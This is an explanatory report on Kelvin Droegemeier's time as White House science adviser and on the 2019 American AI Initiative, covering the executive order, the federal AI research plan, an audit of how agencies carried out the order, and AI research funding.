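# Kelvin Droegemeier and the American AI Initiative, 2019–2021

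## Who is Kelvin Droegemeier, and how much of the White House's AI work was his?

Kelvin Droegemeier is an American meteorologist who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from January 11, 2019 to January 20, 2021, the second half of Donald Trump's first term. On February 11, 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, the first US executive order devoted to artificial intelligence, which launched a government-wide strategy called the American AI Initiative. OSTP was central to the strategy, but two of its other officials, Michael Kratsios and Lynne Parker, did most of the AI work and had begun it before Droegemeier arrived. The projects he started himself mostly concerned the conditions under which university researchers work.

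### What a science adviser controls

OSTP, created in 1976, advises the president and coordinates science policy across agencies with their own budgets. One of them, the National Science Foundation (NSF), is the main federal funder of university research outside medicine. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget request and issues instructions to agencies, and Congress decides how much to appropriate. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel drawn mainly from companies and universities, gives outside advice but cannot carry it out.

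The Select Committee on AI consists of senior agency officials. It was formed in 2018 and chartered by the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body through which the White House coordinates research. Under its charter, the committee identifies priorities, encourages agency programs and looks for ways to open federal data and computers to outside researchers. OMB has a seat on the committee, but the charter gives it no money to distribute.

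A director of OSTP therefore works mainly by persuasion. Droegemeier told the American Institute of Physics's science-policy news service that the office's special power was as a convener (*Transcript of FYI phone interview with Kelvin Droegemeier on 4/19/2019*, 2019). OSTP then had about 65 to 70 people. Droegemeier guessed that its own budget paid for roughly a tenth of them; the rest were on loan, many from the agencies that OSTP was trying to coordinate. He also said that changing the federal budget process was "not going to be possible".

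### From thunderstorms to the White House

Droegemeier earned a doctorate in atmospheric science at the University of Illinois in 1985 and joined the University of Oklahoma the same year. His field was the computer simulation of thunderstorms. In 1989 he co-founded the Center for Analysis and Prediction of Storms with NSF funding. Forecasters could then predict general weather patterns, and the centre aimed to predict individual storms, perhaps hours before they formed. Many people thought this impossible, he recalled in *Kelvin Droegemeier Articulates a Vision for American Science*, an Issues in Science and Technology podcast interview he gave after leaving government. The method worked well enough that the group later collaborated with airlines and started a company. When Droegemeier came to Washington, he was a heavy user of supercomputers but had no research record in AI.

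Droegemeier had a long record in science policy. Presidents of both parties appointed him to the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation and advises the president and Congress. He served on the board from 2004 to 2016, the last four years as vice chairman. He ran research at the University of Oklahoma from 2009 and became the state's secretary of science and technology in 2017.

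In the summer of 2018, Trump chose Droegemeier to direct OSTP, a post that had been empty since January 2017. Scientists mostly welcomed the choice, and John Holdren, Barack Obama's science adviser, called it solid. The Senate confirmed Droegemeier on January 2, 2019, and Vice President Mike Pence held a ceremonial swearing-in on February 11, the day Trump signed the AI order.

Droegemeier also served as acting director of NSF for nearly twelve weeks in the spring of 2020, after France Córdova left and before Sethuraman Panchanathan arrived. This was the only time he ran an agency that awards research grants. Under the 2018 charter, the NSF director is a co-chair of the Select Committee on AI. Droegemeier returned to academia in 2021 and is now a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where he advises the chancellor on science and policy.

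### The speech of February 15, 2019

Four days after the order, Droegemeier gave his first public speech as director, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). He said that American science since 1945 had been a first bold era, and that a "second bold era" was beginning, in which companies, universities and charities would matter as much as government. Only the federal government could respond when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, but he suggested that a start-up might be able to respond to a similar challenge today.

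AI was Droegemeier's main example of what the government did not know about its own research. The subject draws on computer science, applied mathematics, industrial engineering, psychology and ethics, and federal budgets list money by agency and program. Thomas (2019) reported in *Droegemeier Outlines Agenda in First Speech as OSTP Director* that it was therefore hard to find out even how much funding went to AI or how many researchers and students worked on it. GeekWire recorded Droegemeier saying of the future demand for AI and the assets available to meet it, "The answer is that we don't really have a clue." The president had launched a national AI strategy that week.

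Droegemeier's remedy was to treat AI as a "portfolio". The government would first take stock of all research in a field, including work funded by companies, non-profits and universities, and then decide where federal money would add most. He wanted to survey all American research this way every four years. A forecaster himself, he compared the survey to measuring the atmosphere before running a weather model. By April he thought every seven years was more realistic, and he had a draft of how the survey might work. He also wanted to follow it with a look 20 or 30 years ahead, arguing that China plans in decades.

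Droegemeier said at AAAS that a portfolio needs no "wholesale change" in the structure of the budget, according to Walter (2019), in *New White House Science Advisor Outlines His Goals at AAAS Annual Meeting*. That made the idea easy to propose, but its weakness was that a survey could show agencies a gap in AI research without giving anyone new authority to fill it. Thomas noted that Droegemeier had not explained how portfolios differed from existing cross-agency programs, such as the National Nanotechnology Initiative. When AIP asked him about this in April, he replied that those programs were good examples of portfolios, and that he also wanted to bring in private and charitable money.

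The speech's one proposal for new institutions was for "Alpha Institutes", which would bring leading researchers from different sectors together on very ambitious problems, such as eradicating disease or exploring space. Universities and colleges would host them, industry and non-profits would supply most of the money, and simpler rules on intellectual property would make it easier to join. Rush Holt, the head of AAAS, liked the speech but reserved judgement on the institutes, which he told GeekWire were "just talk" at the moment.

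Other listeners' reactions depended on what they had hoped to hear. Hill (2019), who chaired the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, was struck by how many of OSTP's activities involved or could benefit from information technology. Andrew Rosenberg of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said in IFLScience's *White House Science Advisor Uses First Speech as an Opportunity* that he found little of substance in the speech. Neither reaction was really about AI policy, and the speech contained little of it. Droegemeier treated AI as a field to measure and invest in.

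Droegemeier continued to treat AI as one of several important technologies. The administration grouped it with quantum information science, advanced manufacturing, advanced communications and biotechnology as the Industries of the Future. Opening a PCAST meeting in June 2020, Droegemeier called American leadership in these industries a key priority, and in the discussion he returned to partnerships between sectors and a "whole-of-nation" effort. He gave AI no special standing within the group. Years later, in the *Issues in Science and Technology* interview, he argued for planning decades ahead because nobody can know whether AI, quantum computing or something else will matter most.

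### Kratsios, Parker and the AI order

By the time Droegemeier took office, others had set up most of the structure for federal AI policy. Kratsios, then deputy US chief technology officer, announced the Select Committee on AI in May 2018 at a meeting with officials, academics and companies including Google and Microsoft (Vanian, 2018, *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force*). In June, OSTP and the committee approved a working group of agency staff to coordinate AI research spending, according to an announcement at the time by NITRD, the federal program for computing research.

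The committee met for the second time on November 30, 2018. Its co-chairs were Kratsios, Córdova of NSF and Steven Walker, who ran DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. OSTP's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018) shows that by then the working group had been assigned to draft an update to the 2016 national AI research plan. The updated plan came out during Droegemeier's tenure, but the decision to write it was made before he took office.

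Parker joined OSTP as assistant director for AI in August 2018 from the University of Tennessee, where she had spent her career working on teams of cooperating robots. A speaker's biography from SC19, a supercomputing conference, calls her the White House lead for AI policy and says she "helped lead the development" of the 2019 order. A later version, IIC's *Lynne E Parker (Dr)*, adds that she was overseeing how agencies carried it out. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so they are not neutral evidence, but these fit Parker's own account in SC19's *On the Front Lines of the White House AI Initiative* (2019). She described her office's job there as making sure that agencies delivered every action in the order. The biographies also fit the Biden administration's decision to keep Parker and promote her in early 2021 to direct the new National AI Initiative Office, which Reilly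 (2021) reports in *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe’s approach to regulation*.

Kratsios held Droegemeier's old job by the time he gave a public interview at a Washington think tank, CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). In it, he credited Trump with the order and otherwise spoke of what "we" had done. Droegemeier told AIP that Kratsios had done a phenomenal job of "running OSTP from the early days of the administration", although another official, Ted Wackler, had held the title of acting director.

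Droegemeier probably added little to the order in the month before Trump signed it. He recalled that OSTP had 80 or more projects under way when he was preparing for his confirmation hearing, AI among them, and that learning them all so quickly was daunting. He then asked himself what value an academic could bring to an office already doing so much. He told AIP that his answers were the survey of American research and a set of reforms to the research environment. AI policy was not among them, presumably because capable people were already in charge of it. After January 11, 2019 he was formally responsible for OSTP's AI work, though that does not mean he wrote it. He has spoken with pride of the office's part in international principles for AI ethics.

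The work was divided in the same way at PCAST. Droegemeier chaired the council, which adopted recommendations on AI on June 30, 2020, including a large increase in research funding. PCAST's *Summary of the Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors* (2020) records that Darío Gil led the subcommittee that prepared the recommendations and presented them to the council. Parker was the subcommittee's expert from OSTP, and Kratsios briefed the members on the administration's AI policy. Droegemeier's more personal contribution to PCAST was a committee of students and early-career researchers. He later said he had missed his own students, and he went ahead with the committee although some people worried that its young members would criticise the president on Twitter.

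### Records that could settle authorship

Drafts of the 2019 order, officials' comments on them, and Droegemeier's correspondence from January and February 2019 would show who wrote what. The public has been able to request presidential records from Trump's first term under the Freedom of Information Act since January 20, 2026. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, filed its first requests that day.

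Getting an answer is harder, because archivists must withhold some material, including confidential advice, according to the Trump Presidential Library's *Research Questions*. Drafts of an executive order could easily count as confidential advice. The archivists must also notify representatives of the former president and the incumbent before releasing anything, and either president may claim executive privilege. For papers from 2019, Trump is both the former president and the incumbent. The library's replies so far have not always been reliable. It told the *Washington Post* that it had no records of Trump's first-term Twitter messages and told another requester on the same day that it did, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump DMs don’t exist*.

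The law behind this access, the Presidential Records Act, is in dispute. The Justice Department declared it unconstitutional on April 1, 2026. On May 20 a federal judge ordered White House staff to keep obeying it, and the administration appealed, according to *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) by American Oversight, one of the plaintiffs. Hallas (2026) reported in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* that the appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer hard in October. Whatever the outcome, a researcher could also ask OSTP for its own agency records, which fall directly under the Freedom of Information Act according to the regulations published in the eCFR.

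### The Joint Committee on the Research Environment

Authorship is much clearer for the Joint Committee on the Research Environment, which Droegemeier created within the National Science and Technology Council in the spring of 2019. It had four work streams, matching concerns he had laid out to AIP that April:

- cutting paperwork that serves no practical purpose;
- making laboratories safe and welcoming, and free of sexual harassment;
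- upholding integrity in the conduct of research;
- protecting research from theft and foreign interference, which officials call research security.

Droegemeier has repeatedly cited surveys showing that university faculty with federal grants spent 42 to 44 percent of their project time on administration. He later conceded that OSTP had made some progress on reducing this paperwork, "but not nearly enough".

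Droegemeier's work went furthest on research security. Federal agencies were already acting against what they saw as the exploitation of American research, above all by China. The Department of Energy, for instance, had barred its staff and grantees from recruitment programs run by certain foreign governments. Droegemeier told AIP that OSTP had stayed largely out of the matter because it had no director, and that every university president he met had named it among their chief worries. The work eventually led to National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) of January 2021, which sets national policy on research security. Droegemeier says the memorandum is meant to help researchers know whom they can trust while keeping international collaboration open. Although the president issued it, Droegemeier counts it among his most exciting achievements in office. He has also said that colleagues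 shaped his ideas and that they settled much of the work by consensus.

Some researchers feared that the campaign would target people because of their ancestry. On the day *Science* reported that the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas had dismissed Chinese scientists after inquiries from the National Institutes of Health, AIP's interviewers asked Droegemeier whether the FBI and other agencies were casting suspicion on everyone of Chinese descent and discouraging collaboration. He answered that the threat was real and that faculty had come to accept this. He also said that the country must not discriminate against foreign researchers or deter them from coming, and that the hard part was finding the right balance.

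That reply accepts the objection in principle but does not resolve it in practice, because it gives no test for telling a security risk from an ordinary foreign connection. It also mentions only visitors from abroad, although the complaint included Americans of Chinese descent. Droegemeier's answer was to bring all the parties together to work out the problem. More than a year later, in June 2020, he told PCAST that policy recommendations and guidance for universities were still to come.

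## What did the 2019 order tell agencies to do, and how much was done?

The 2019 order gave agencies tasks in research, data, regulation, standards, training and security, some with deadlines. One major document came out on time and several others were late. In late 2022, a Stanford team could confirm that agencies had carried out about two-fifths of the order's requirements.

### The text of the order

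In *Executive Order 13859* (2019), Trump set out five principles for the United States: drive technological breakthroughs in AI, develop technical standards while lowering barriers to testing and use, train workers, foster public trust while protecting civil liberties, and open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology away from rivals. The order then lists six objectives, and most of it consists of duties under them.

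The order had the Select Committee on AI coordinate the work, and the committee's co-chairs decided which agencies counted as "implementing agencies". The order also gave Droegemeier, as OSTP director, three supporting roles. He and OMB received agencies' AI research plans. He also worked with OMB on a memorandum about regulation and with the national security adviser on a plan to protect American technology.

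The order required heads of agencies that fund AI research to "consider" it a priority and budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization". Each year they also had to tell OMB and OSTP which programs the priority covered and estimate the spending on each. The order didn't specify how much to budget, so an agency could arguably comply with the budget it already had.

The order required every agency to look for data and models that outside researchers could use, subject to privacy and security limits. OMB had to ask the public which data and models it wanted. Six agencies, including the Department of Energy and NSF, had to give AI projects priority on their high-performance computers "to the extent appropriate". The Select Committee had to advise the president on cloud computing.

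OMB's memorandum was to guide agencies on when and how to regulate uses of AI, and agencies with regulatory powers then had 180 days to send OMB plans for following it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards, had to plan the government's part in writing AI standards. Agencies that award educational grants had to favor AI within existing fellowship and service programs, with preference for American citizens. The plan to protect American technology could be classified.

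The order appropriated no money, and all its duties were "subject to the availability of appropriations". It also did not give anyone a right to sue an agency for ignoring it.

The order oddly defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including research on core techniques, prototypes, applications, infrastructure, data sets and standards. This definition is circular and describes a budget category. It makes some sense for the section on research, where agencies had to decide what spending to count, but it doesn't help with the section on regulation, where an agency that oversees cars or medical devices needs to know which products are in scope.

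### Deadlines and deliveries

The table compares the order's main deadlines, counted from February 11, 2019, with what agencies delivered. Many of the results come from the Stanford team's audit, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023).

| Deliverable | Due | Delivered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB notice asking the public which federal data and models to improve | May 12, 2019 | July 10, 2019 | Two months late |
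| Select Committee advice on AI education and the workforce | May 12, 2019 | Unconfirmed | No public proof in the audit |
| OMB guidance on inventories of data and source code | June 11, 2019 | Unconfirmed | No public proof in the audit |
| Action plan to protect US technology | June 11, 2019 | No public date | Could be classified |
| NIST plan for federal work on standards | August 10, 2019 | August 9, 2019 | On time |
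| Select Committee report on cloud computing | August 10, 2019 | Late 2020 | More than a year late |
| OMB memorandum on regulating AI | August 10, 2019 | Draft January 2020, final November 17, 2020 | 15 months late |
| Agencies' plans for following the memorandum | May 2021 | 5 of 41 agencies by November 2022 | Mostly missing |

NIST and OMB both had 180 days, but OMB had the harder job. NIST led work on a plan for federal participation in standards bodies, with help from other agencies, and the plan imposed no rules on companies. OMB had to write guidance for every agency that might regulate AI. It had to coordinate with OSTP and two White House policy councils, then publish a draft for comment before issuing the final version. OMB published its draft five months after the final version was due and took another ten months to finish.

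The delay also held up the agencies' plans, which were due 180 days after the final memorandum was issued. If OMB had met its deadline, the plans would have been due in February 2020. Instead they were due in May 2021, four months after Trump left office.

### The June 2019 research plan

Work on a new research plan had begun before the order, so the order did not ask for one. In August 2018 the administration told the Select Committee to refresh the national plan of 2016, and in September the committee asked the public how to do so. Nearly 50 researchers, professional societies and others replied. Agencies made their own assessments, and three interagency groups reviewed the results. The outcome was the National Science & Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), with a cover letter dated June 21. The plan lists Droegemeier as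 the council's chair, but Kratsios signed the letter and Parker was on the writing team.

Nobody who commented wanted to drop any of the seven strategies from 2016. The committee therefore kept the old text, with minor edits, and put its additions in shaded boxes above it. The 2019 version has eight strategies:

1. make long-term investments in AI research;
2. develop effective methods for people and AI to work together;
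3. understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI;
4. ensure the safety and security of AI systems;
5. develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI;
6. measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks;
7. better understand the need for AI researchers;
8. expand public-private partnerships.

The eighth strategy, which calls for more public-private partnerships, is new. Many public commenters had called for closer work with companies, whose spending on AI research had risen fast. The committee described four kinds of partnership: individual joint projects, joint programs of open basic research, shared research infrastructure, and training. For example, NSF and the Partnership on AI, an organization that studies the effects of AI, had already agreed to fund research that combined social and technical questions. The idea suited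 Droegemeier's interest in partnerships between sectors, although the committee had asked for comments months before he took office.

The committee deliberately limited the plan to research, leaving out regulation. It also did not set an agenda for each agency, and expected that detailed roadmaps would have to follow. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) shows that the Biden administration found the 2019 strategies broadly valid and added a ninth strategy on international collaboration.

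### Safety in the research plan

The 2019 addition to the safety strategy deals mostly with attacks on machine-learning systems. An attacker can fool a system with specially designed inputs (adversarial examples), corrupt the data it learns from (data poisoning), or extract private information from it (model inversion). The National Science & Technology Council acknowledged that technical solutions "remain elusive". It wanted safety considered throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring. It also called for ways to create, evaluate, deploy and contain AI safely, and said these methods should "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI".

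The older text below gives four reasons why AI is hard to make safe. Testers cannot try every situation a system may meet in a complex environment. A system that keeps learning after deployment may behave unpredictably. The people who use a system affect how well it works. Programmers may also fail to translate human goals into computer instructions, known as goal misspecification. The strategy then calls for research on explainability, trust, verification and validation, security against attacks, and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment".

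The passage on long-term safety is two sentences long. It starts from the possibility that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. To keep such systems safe, it calls for research on:

- self-monitoring designs that check whether a system still behaves in line with its designers' original goals;
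- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- value learning, in which a system infers the values, goals or intentions of its users;
- value frameworks that are provably resistant to self-modification.

This passage dates from 2016, and the 2019 addition to the strategy does not mention self-improvement or value alignment by name. The committee also listed recent agency work on safety and security. Three entries, two from the intelligence agencies' research arm and one from DARPA, were programs to defend AI systems against attacks. The others were Transportation Department guidance on automated vehicles and a general Defense Department commitment to lead in "military ethics and AI safety". None was specifically about systems that modify themselves. The first Trump administration kept long-term safety on the official list of research problems, but the plan attached no program or money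 to it.

### The summit and the year-one report

In September 2019 the White House held a Summit on AI in Government. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff, said that the government funds research, supplies data and decides whether to regulate. The government also uses AI, and FedScoop's *White House AI Summit focuses on government as a user* reports that this role was the main focus, with examples from the Defense Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Institutes of Health. The order's only provision on government use of AI was for the Select Committee to advise another council on AI and the modernization of federal technology.

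By February 2020, government use of AI had become one of the initiative's six main elements, according to OSTP's first-year report, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). Kratsios and Parker signed the opening letter, which lists several firsts: an international statement of AI principles, a strategy for AI standards, a government-wide count of non-defense AI research spending, and an "AI regulatory document".

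Two of these claims are well supported when checked against the order. The standards strategy was the NIST plan, which was on time. The order only required agencies to report their spending figures to OMB and OSTP, but the administration also published them. The claim about regulation is weaker because the document was OMB's draft memorandum, and the final version was already six months overdue. OSTP called it "proposed" in the report's summary, but Kratsios and Parker left that word out of their letter. The cloud computing report was also six months overdue.

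Other achievements in the report were not tasks under the order. The principles came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the order did not mention them. OSTP's timeline of actions to advance the initiative includes a summit with industry in May 2018 and a budget memorandum from July 2018, both before the initiative existed. The report is a useful list of what the administration was doing about AI, but a poor guide to how far agencies had carried out the order.

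### The Stanford audit

Lawrence, Cui and Ho first published their findings in December 2022 through Stanford's AI policy institute, HAI, in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. They identified 45 requirements, such as instructions that an official "shall publish" or "shall consider" something, in the 2019 order, the December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had met each one, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was ambiguous.

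Lawrence and colleagues confirmed that agencies had implemented 9 of the 2019 order's 23 requirements (39 percent) and found that they had missed 1 (4 percent). They could not establish the status of the other 13 (57 percent). (The summary table in the 2023 paper has the headings "implemented" and "not implemented" the wrong way round, as a comparison with the text shows.) The confirmed share was lower for the later measures, at 13 percent for the December 2020 order and 17 percent for the Act. Overall, it was 27 percent.

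The 57 percent should not count as failures, because the researchers relied on public documents and an agency can "consider" AI a priority without publishing anything about it. Across the two executive orders, agencies did better on requirements that specified a product and a deadline. This suggests that the order's vaguer duties were easier to neglect as well as harder to check.

The clearest shortfall was in the plans that agencies owed OMB after the memorandum on regulation. The memorandum did not specify which agencies had to write one. The researchers asked a member of the Select Committee but got no answer, so they made their own list of 41: cabinet-level departments and agencies, 19 independent regulators, and the foreign aid agency USAID. Only five had published plans by November 2022: USAID, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the departments of Energy, Health and Human Services,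 and Veterans Affairs.

The five plans varied widely. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes it could use to regulate AI, 10 regulatory barriers to the use of AI and four planned regulatory actions. The Transportation Department, which oversees the safety of aircraft and cars, had published nothing.

Some of the 36 agencies without plans may not have had to write one, since the list was an estimate. Others may have sent plans to OMB privately, although the memorandum told agencies to post them online. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the poor results to a lack of expertise, leadership and staff, made worse by vague instructions. The Biden administration shares responsibility for the missing plans because it was in office when they fell due.

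### Complaints about money and detail

Critics found the strategy incomplete and underfunded. Nine months after the order, Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* (2019) reported that unresolved basic questions were still hindering a coherent approach while China invested heavily in AI. One was how closely American companies and researchers should work with foreign counterparts. According to ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office*, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, called for far more research money in August 2020 and treated the administration's proposal to double AI research spending as only a start.

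In its defense, the administration argued that the government should not try to direct the field. In their February 2020 letter, Kratsios and Parker wrote that America would keep its lead "not through top-down government policies" but through an "innovation ecosystem" of agencies, universities, companies and nonprofits. OSTP added that the government could not and should not be the main driver of innovation, and pointed to the president's request to double non-defense AI research spending in two years.

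This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wanted a detailed industrial plan. It is less convincing about funding, because OSTP itself said the government had a critical role in funding long-term basic research, and Congress doesn't have to approve a budget request.

### From executive order to statute

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 built on Trump's AI strategy and gave federal AI policy a firmer legal basis. It became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense bill, after Congress overrode Trump's veto. The veto was unrelated to AI. Trump objected that the bill did not address Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post.

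The Act made OSTP responsible for coordinating a National AI Initiative, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). It directed NSF to fund AI research and education and to set up a task force on a national computing resource for researchers. It also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Mercatus Center's *AI Policy Challenges* describes the Act as focused on study and coordination rather than explicit regulation.

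Congress also supplied a more usable definition of AI. The Act, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, defines it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. Trump's January 2025 AI order uses this definition instead of the one from 2019.

The Act also required a National AI Initiative Office to serve as a central point of contact for federal AI work. Droegemeier, as OSTP director, formally created it in January 2021, days before he left. By the time of the Stanford audit, it ran a portal for AI researchers and kept public lists of AI laws and agency documents. Its current status is unclear. The House committee's background paper for a January 2026 hearing describes OSTP's role under the Act without mentioning the office.

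The Act remains in the US Code, and in January 2026 the committee was considering how to reauthorize it. The 2019 order also appears to be still in force, although its deadlines passed long ago. Trump revoked two of Joe Biden's AI orders in 2025, but no president seems to have revoked this one. The administration now works from its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls on OSTP to publish another update of the research plan. In *AI've Got a Plan*, his Senate testimony that September, Kratsios (2025) called the Action Plan "a giant leap" beyond the first steps of the American AI Initiative, which he misdated to 2018.

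## Did AI research get the money, data and computing power it was promised?

Federal AI research received more money after the 2019 order, but far less than PCAST recommended. The administration promised to double non-defense AI research spending by fiscal 2022, but a change in accounting makes it hard to tell whether it did. During the pandemic, researchers gained free access to a large collection of scientific papers and temporary access to supercomputers. PCAST's proposal for large new research institutes was not carried out, although some of its ideas reappeared in 2025 in the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up science with AI.

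### From a memorandum to an appropriation

The order told agencies to treat AI research as a priority, but funding depends on the yearly budget process. Each summer, OSTP and OMB send agencies a memo on which research to favor in the fiscal year that starts in October of the following year. Agencies draft their budgets and OMB revises them. The president then sends Congress a request, usually in February, and Congress may agree to "none, part, or all" of it, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators.

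*FY 2020 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Mulvaney and Kratsios, 2018), issued in July 2018, was the last memorandum before Droegemeier's arrival. Mulvaney and Kratsios grouped AI with quantum information science and supercomputing in one of eight priority areas. They devoted one sentence there to AI research, asking agencies to invest in machine learning, autonomous systems and applications involving people and technology.

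Droegemeier signed the next two memoranda with Russell Vought of OMB, and the first clearly reflects his interests. In *Fiscal Year 2021 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Droegemeier (2019) opened with the "Second Bold Era" of his AAAS speech and told agencies to support the four aims of his committee on the research environment. They also asked for research on how predictable the Earth system is, "from individual thunderstorms to long-term global change". They now included AI among the Industries of the Future, but still gave it only one sentence of general guidance, which referred agencies to the 2019 order and the eight strategies of the research plan.

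The August 2020 memorandum, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, was much more specific. In it, Vought and Droegemeier (2020) made the Industries of the Future the top research priority and repeated Trump's commitment to double non-defense AI funding. They asked for work on ethics, machine learning that needs less data, trustworthy AI and new hardware, and for national institutes and testbeds. Most of the memorandum outside AI carried over from 2019, and Thomas and Schwarber of AIP found few major changes in four of its five themes.

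This second memorandum guided agencies' proposals for fiscal 2022, but it was Joe Biden who sent Congress that year's request in May 2021. Only the fiscal 2021 budget went through the whole cycle, from memorandum to appropriation, while Droegemeier was in office.

### The promise to double AI spending

NITRD published the first government-wide count of AI research spending in September 2019. The administration had requested $973.5 million for AI research outside the Defense Department for fiscal 2020, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019). Defense agencies did not release detailed AI budgets, but Kratsios said that September that their programs came to nearly $1 billion. Congress appropriated more for non-defense AI than the administration had requested, about $1.118 billion, according to AI Business' *White House to increase non-defense AI spending to $1.5b in 2021*.

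In February 2020 Trump requested $1.5 billion for AI R&D in fiscal 2021 and pledged to double AI and quantum spending by 2022. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* divides the request into $912 million for programs mainly about AI and $590.5 million for AI-related work in other fields, such as robotics. The request was 54 percent higher than the administration's previous one, but only 34 percent higher than what Congress had appropriated. More than half of it, $830 million, was for NSF.

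The same budget would have cut federal research as a whole. The White House advertised its $142.2 billion request for research and development as a 6 percent increase over Trump's fiscal 2020 request. But agencies had about $156 billion in fiscal 2020, so the new request was a cut of about 9 percent. NSF's total would have fallen from $8.28 billion to $7.74 billion even as its AI spending rose, which meant deeper cuts to its other research.

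Droegemeier testified on the request that February at the House Science Committee hearing *A Review of the Administration's Federal Research and Development Budget Proposal*. The administration argued that competition between great powers called for concentrating on the Industries of the Future. In its budget memoranda, it also told agencies to leave more of the later-stage energy research to companies. These arguments support moving money between fields and spending less on development, but they do little to explain a cut to NSF, which mostly funds basic research that companies have little reason to pay for.

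Congress rejected the cut and gave NSF about $8.49 billion for fiscal 2021. It also provided some of the AI money. The Energy Department, excluding its nuclear weapons agency, spent $89.9 million on programs mainly about AI in fiscal 2020, and Congress provided $149.7 million for fiscal 2021, according to NITRD (2021).

The *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Information Science Research and Development Summary* said the Trump administration was "well on its way" to doubling non-defense AI research funding. But Biden requested only about $1.7 billion for fiscal 2022, 11 percent more than Trump's last request. Doubling the fiscal 2020 request would have taken $1.95 billion, and doubling the fiscal 2020 appropriation $2.24 billion.

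Congress could still have appropriated more than Biden requested, but the published totals don't show whether it did. In its next report, NITRD included all unclassified Defense Department programs for the first time, which Federal Budget IQ warned would make years hard to compare. The fiscal 2022 total on this wider count is $2.9 billion. Some of the apparent increase, which is far more than a doubling, comes from counting more agencies. NITRD still calls the series "nondefense" on its website, although its list of agencies includes the Space Force and the Missile Defense Agency. A report that Congress had requested on the Industries of the Future doesn't answer the question either, because OSTP (2022) repeated the Trump administration's baseline and left the figures for fiscal 2021 and 2022 for later.

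### PCAST's tenfold increase

Droegemeier asked PCAST for a report on the Industries of the Future at its first meeting, in late 2019. Three subcommittees wrote the recommendations, led by Darío Gil, then director of IBM Research, on AI and quantum information science, Cathy Bessant of Bank of America on the workforce, and A. N. Sreeram of Dow on national laboratories. The final report had three pillars: research partnerships between sectors, new institutes that combine several of the five fields, and a larger qualified workforce. When members approved the recommendations in June 2020, Droegemeier told them, "This is not a report that is going to sit on a shelf," according to Schwarber (2020), in *PCAST Delivers Roadmap to Spur ‘Industries of the Future’*. He also said that many of the recommendations were already under consideration for the fiscal 2022 request.

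PCAST's most expensive AI recommendation was to raise non-defense AI research spending tenfold, from $1 billion in 2020 to $10 billion in 2030. Spending would reach $2 billion in 2022, $4 billion in 2024, $6 billion in 2026 and $8 billion in 2028. The plan required average growth of about 26 percent a year, with faster growth early on: 41 percent a year until 2024, compared with 12 percent a year between 2028 and 2030.

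NSF planned to spend about $487 million on AI in fiscal 2020. (Lewis-Burke Associates' *PCAST Issues Recommendations to Grow Research and Workforce Opportunities* (2020) misprints this as billion.) PCAST believed that raising the figure to $1 billion would fund 1,000 more awards with no loss of quality. That is about $500,000 an award. PCAST also expected companies' AI research spending to pass $100 billion a year within five years, so even $10 billion of public money would be small by comparison. It wanted the federal share to go to problems such as learning from less data, reasoning about cause and effect, and developing hardware to succeed today's graphics processors.

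The table compares PCAST's targets with the federal figures for the years reached so far.

| Fiscal year | PCAST target | Reported AI research money | Defense counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1 billion | $1.1 billion appropriated | No |
| 2022 | $2 billion | $1.7 billion requested | No |
| 2022 | $2 billion | $2.9 billion spent | Yes, if unclassified |
| 2024 | $4 billion | $3.0 billion appropriated | Yes, if unclassified |
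| 2026 | $6 billion | No total published by July 2026 | – |

The 2024 target excluded defense, but federal spending was about $1 billion below it even with defense included. Growth had also nearly stopped. Agencies spent $2.9 billion in fiscal 2022 and $3.1 billion in fiscal 2023, and NITRD puts the 2024 appropriation slightly lower. Biden requested $3.3 billion for fiscal 2025, which would have had to rise about 80 percent to reach $6 billion the following year. As of July 2026, the newest supplement on NITRD's list was for fiscal 2025, published in November 2024.

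PCAST wanted companies to provide part of the research infrastructure by pledging equipment, such as clusters of powerful computers, to universities. It wanted NIST and the National Institutes of Health to prepare large data sets for AI research. It also wanted federal agencies to host visiting AI fellows and form partnerships with industry to put research into use.

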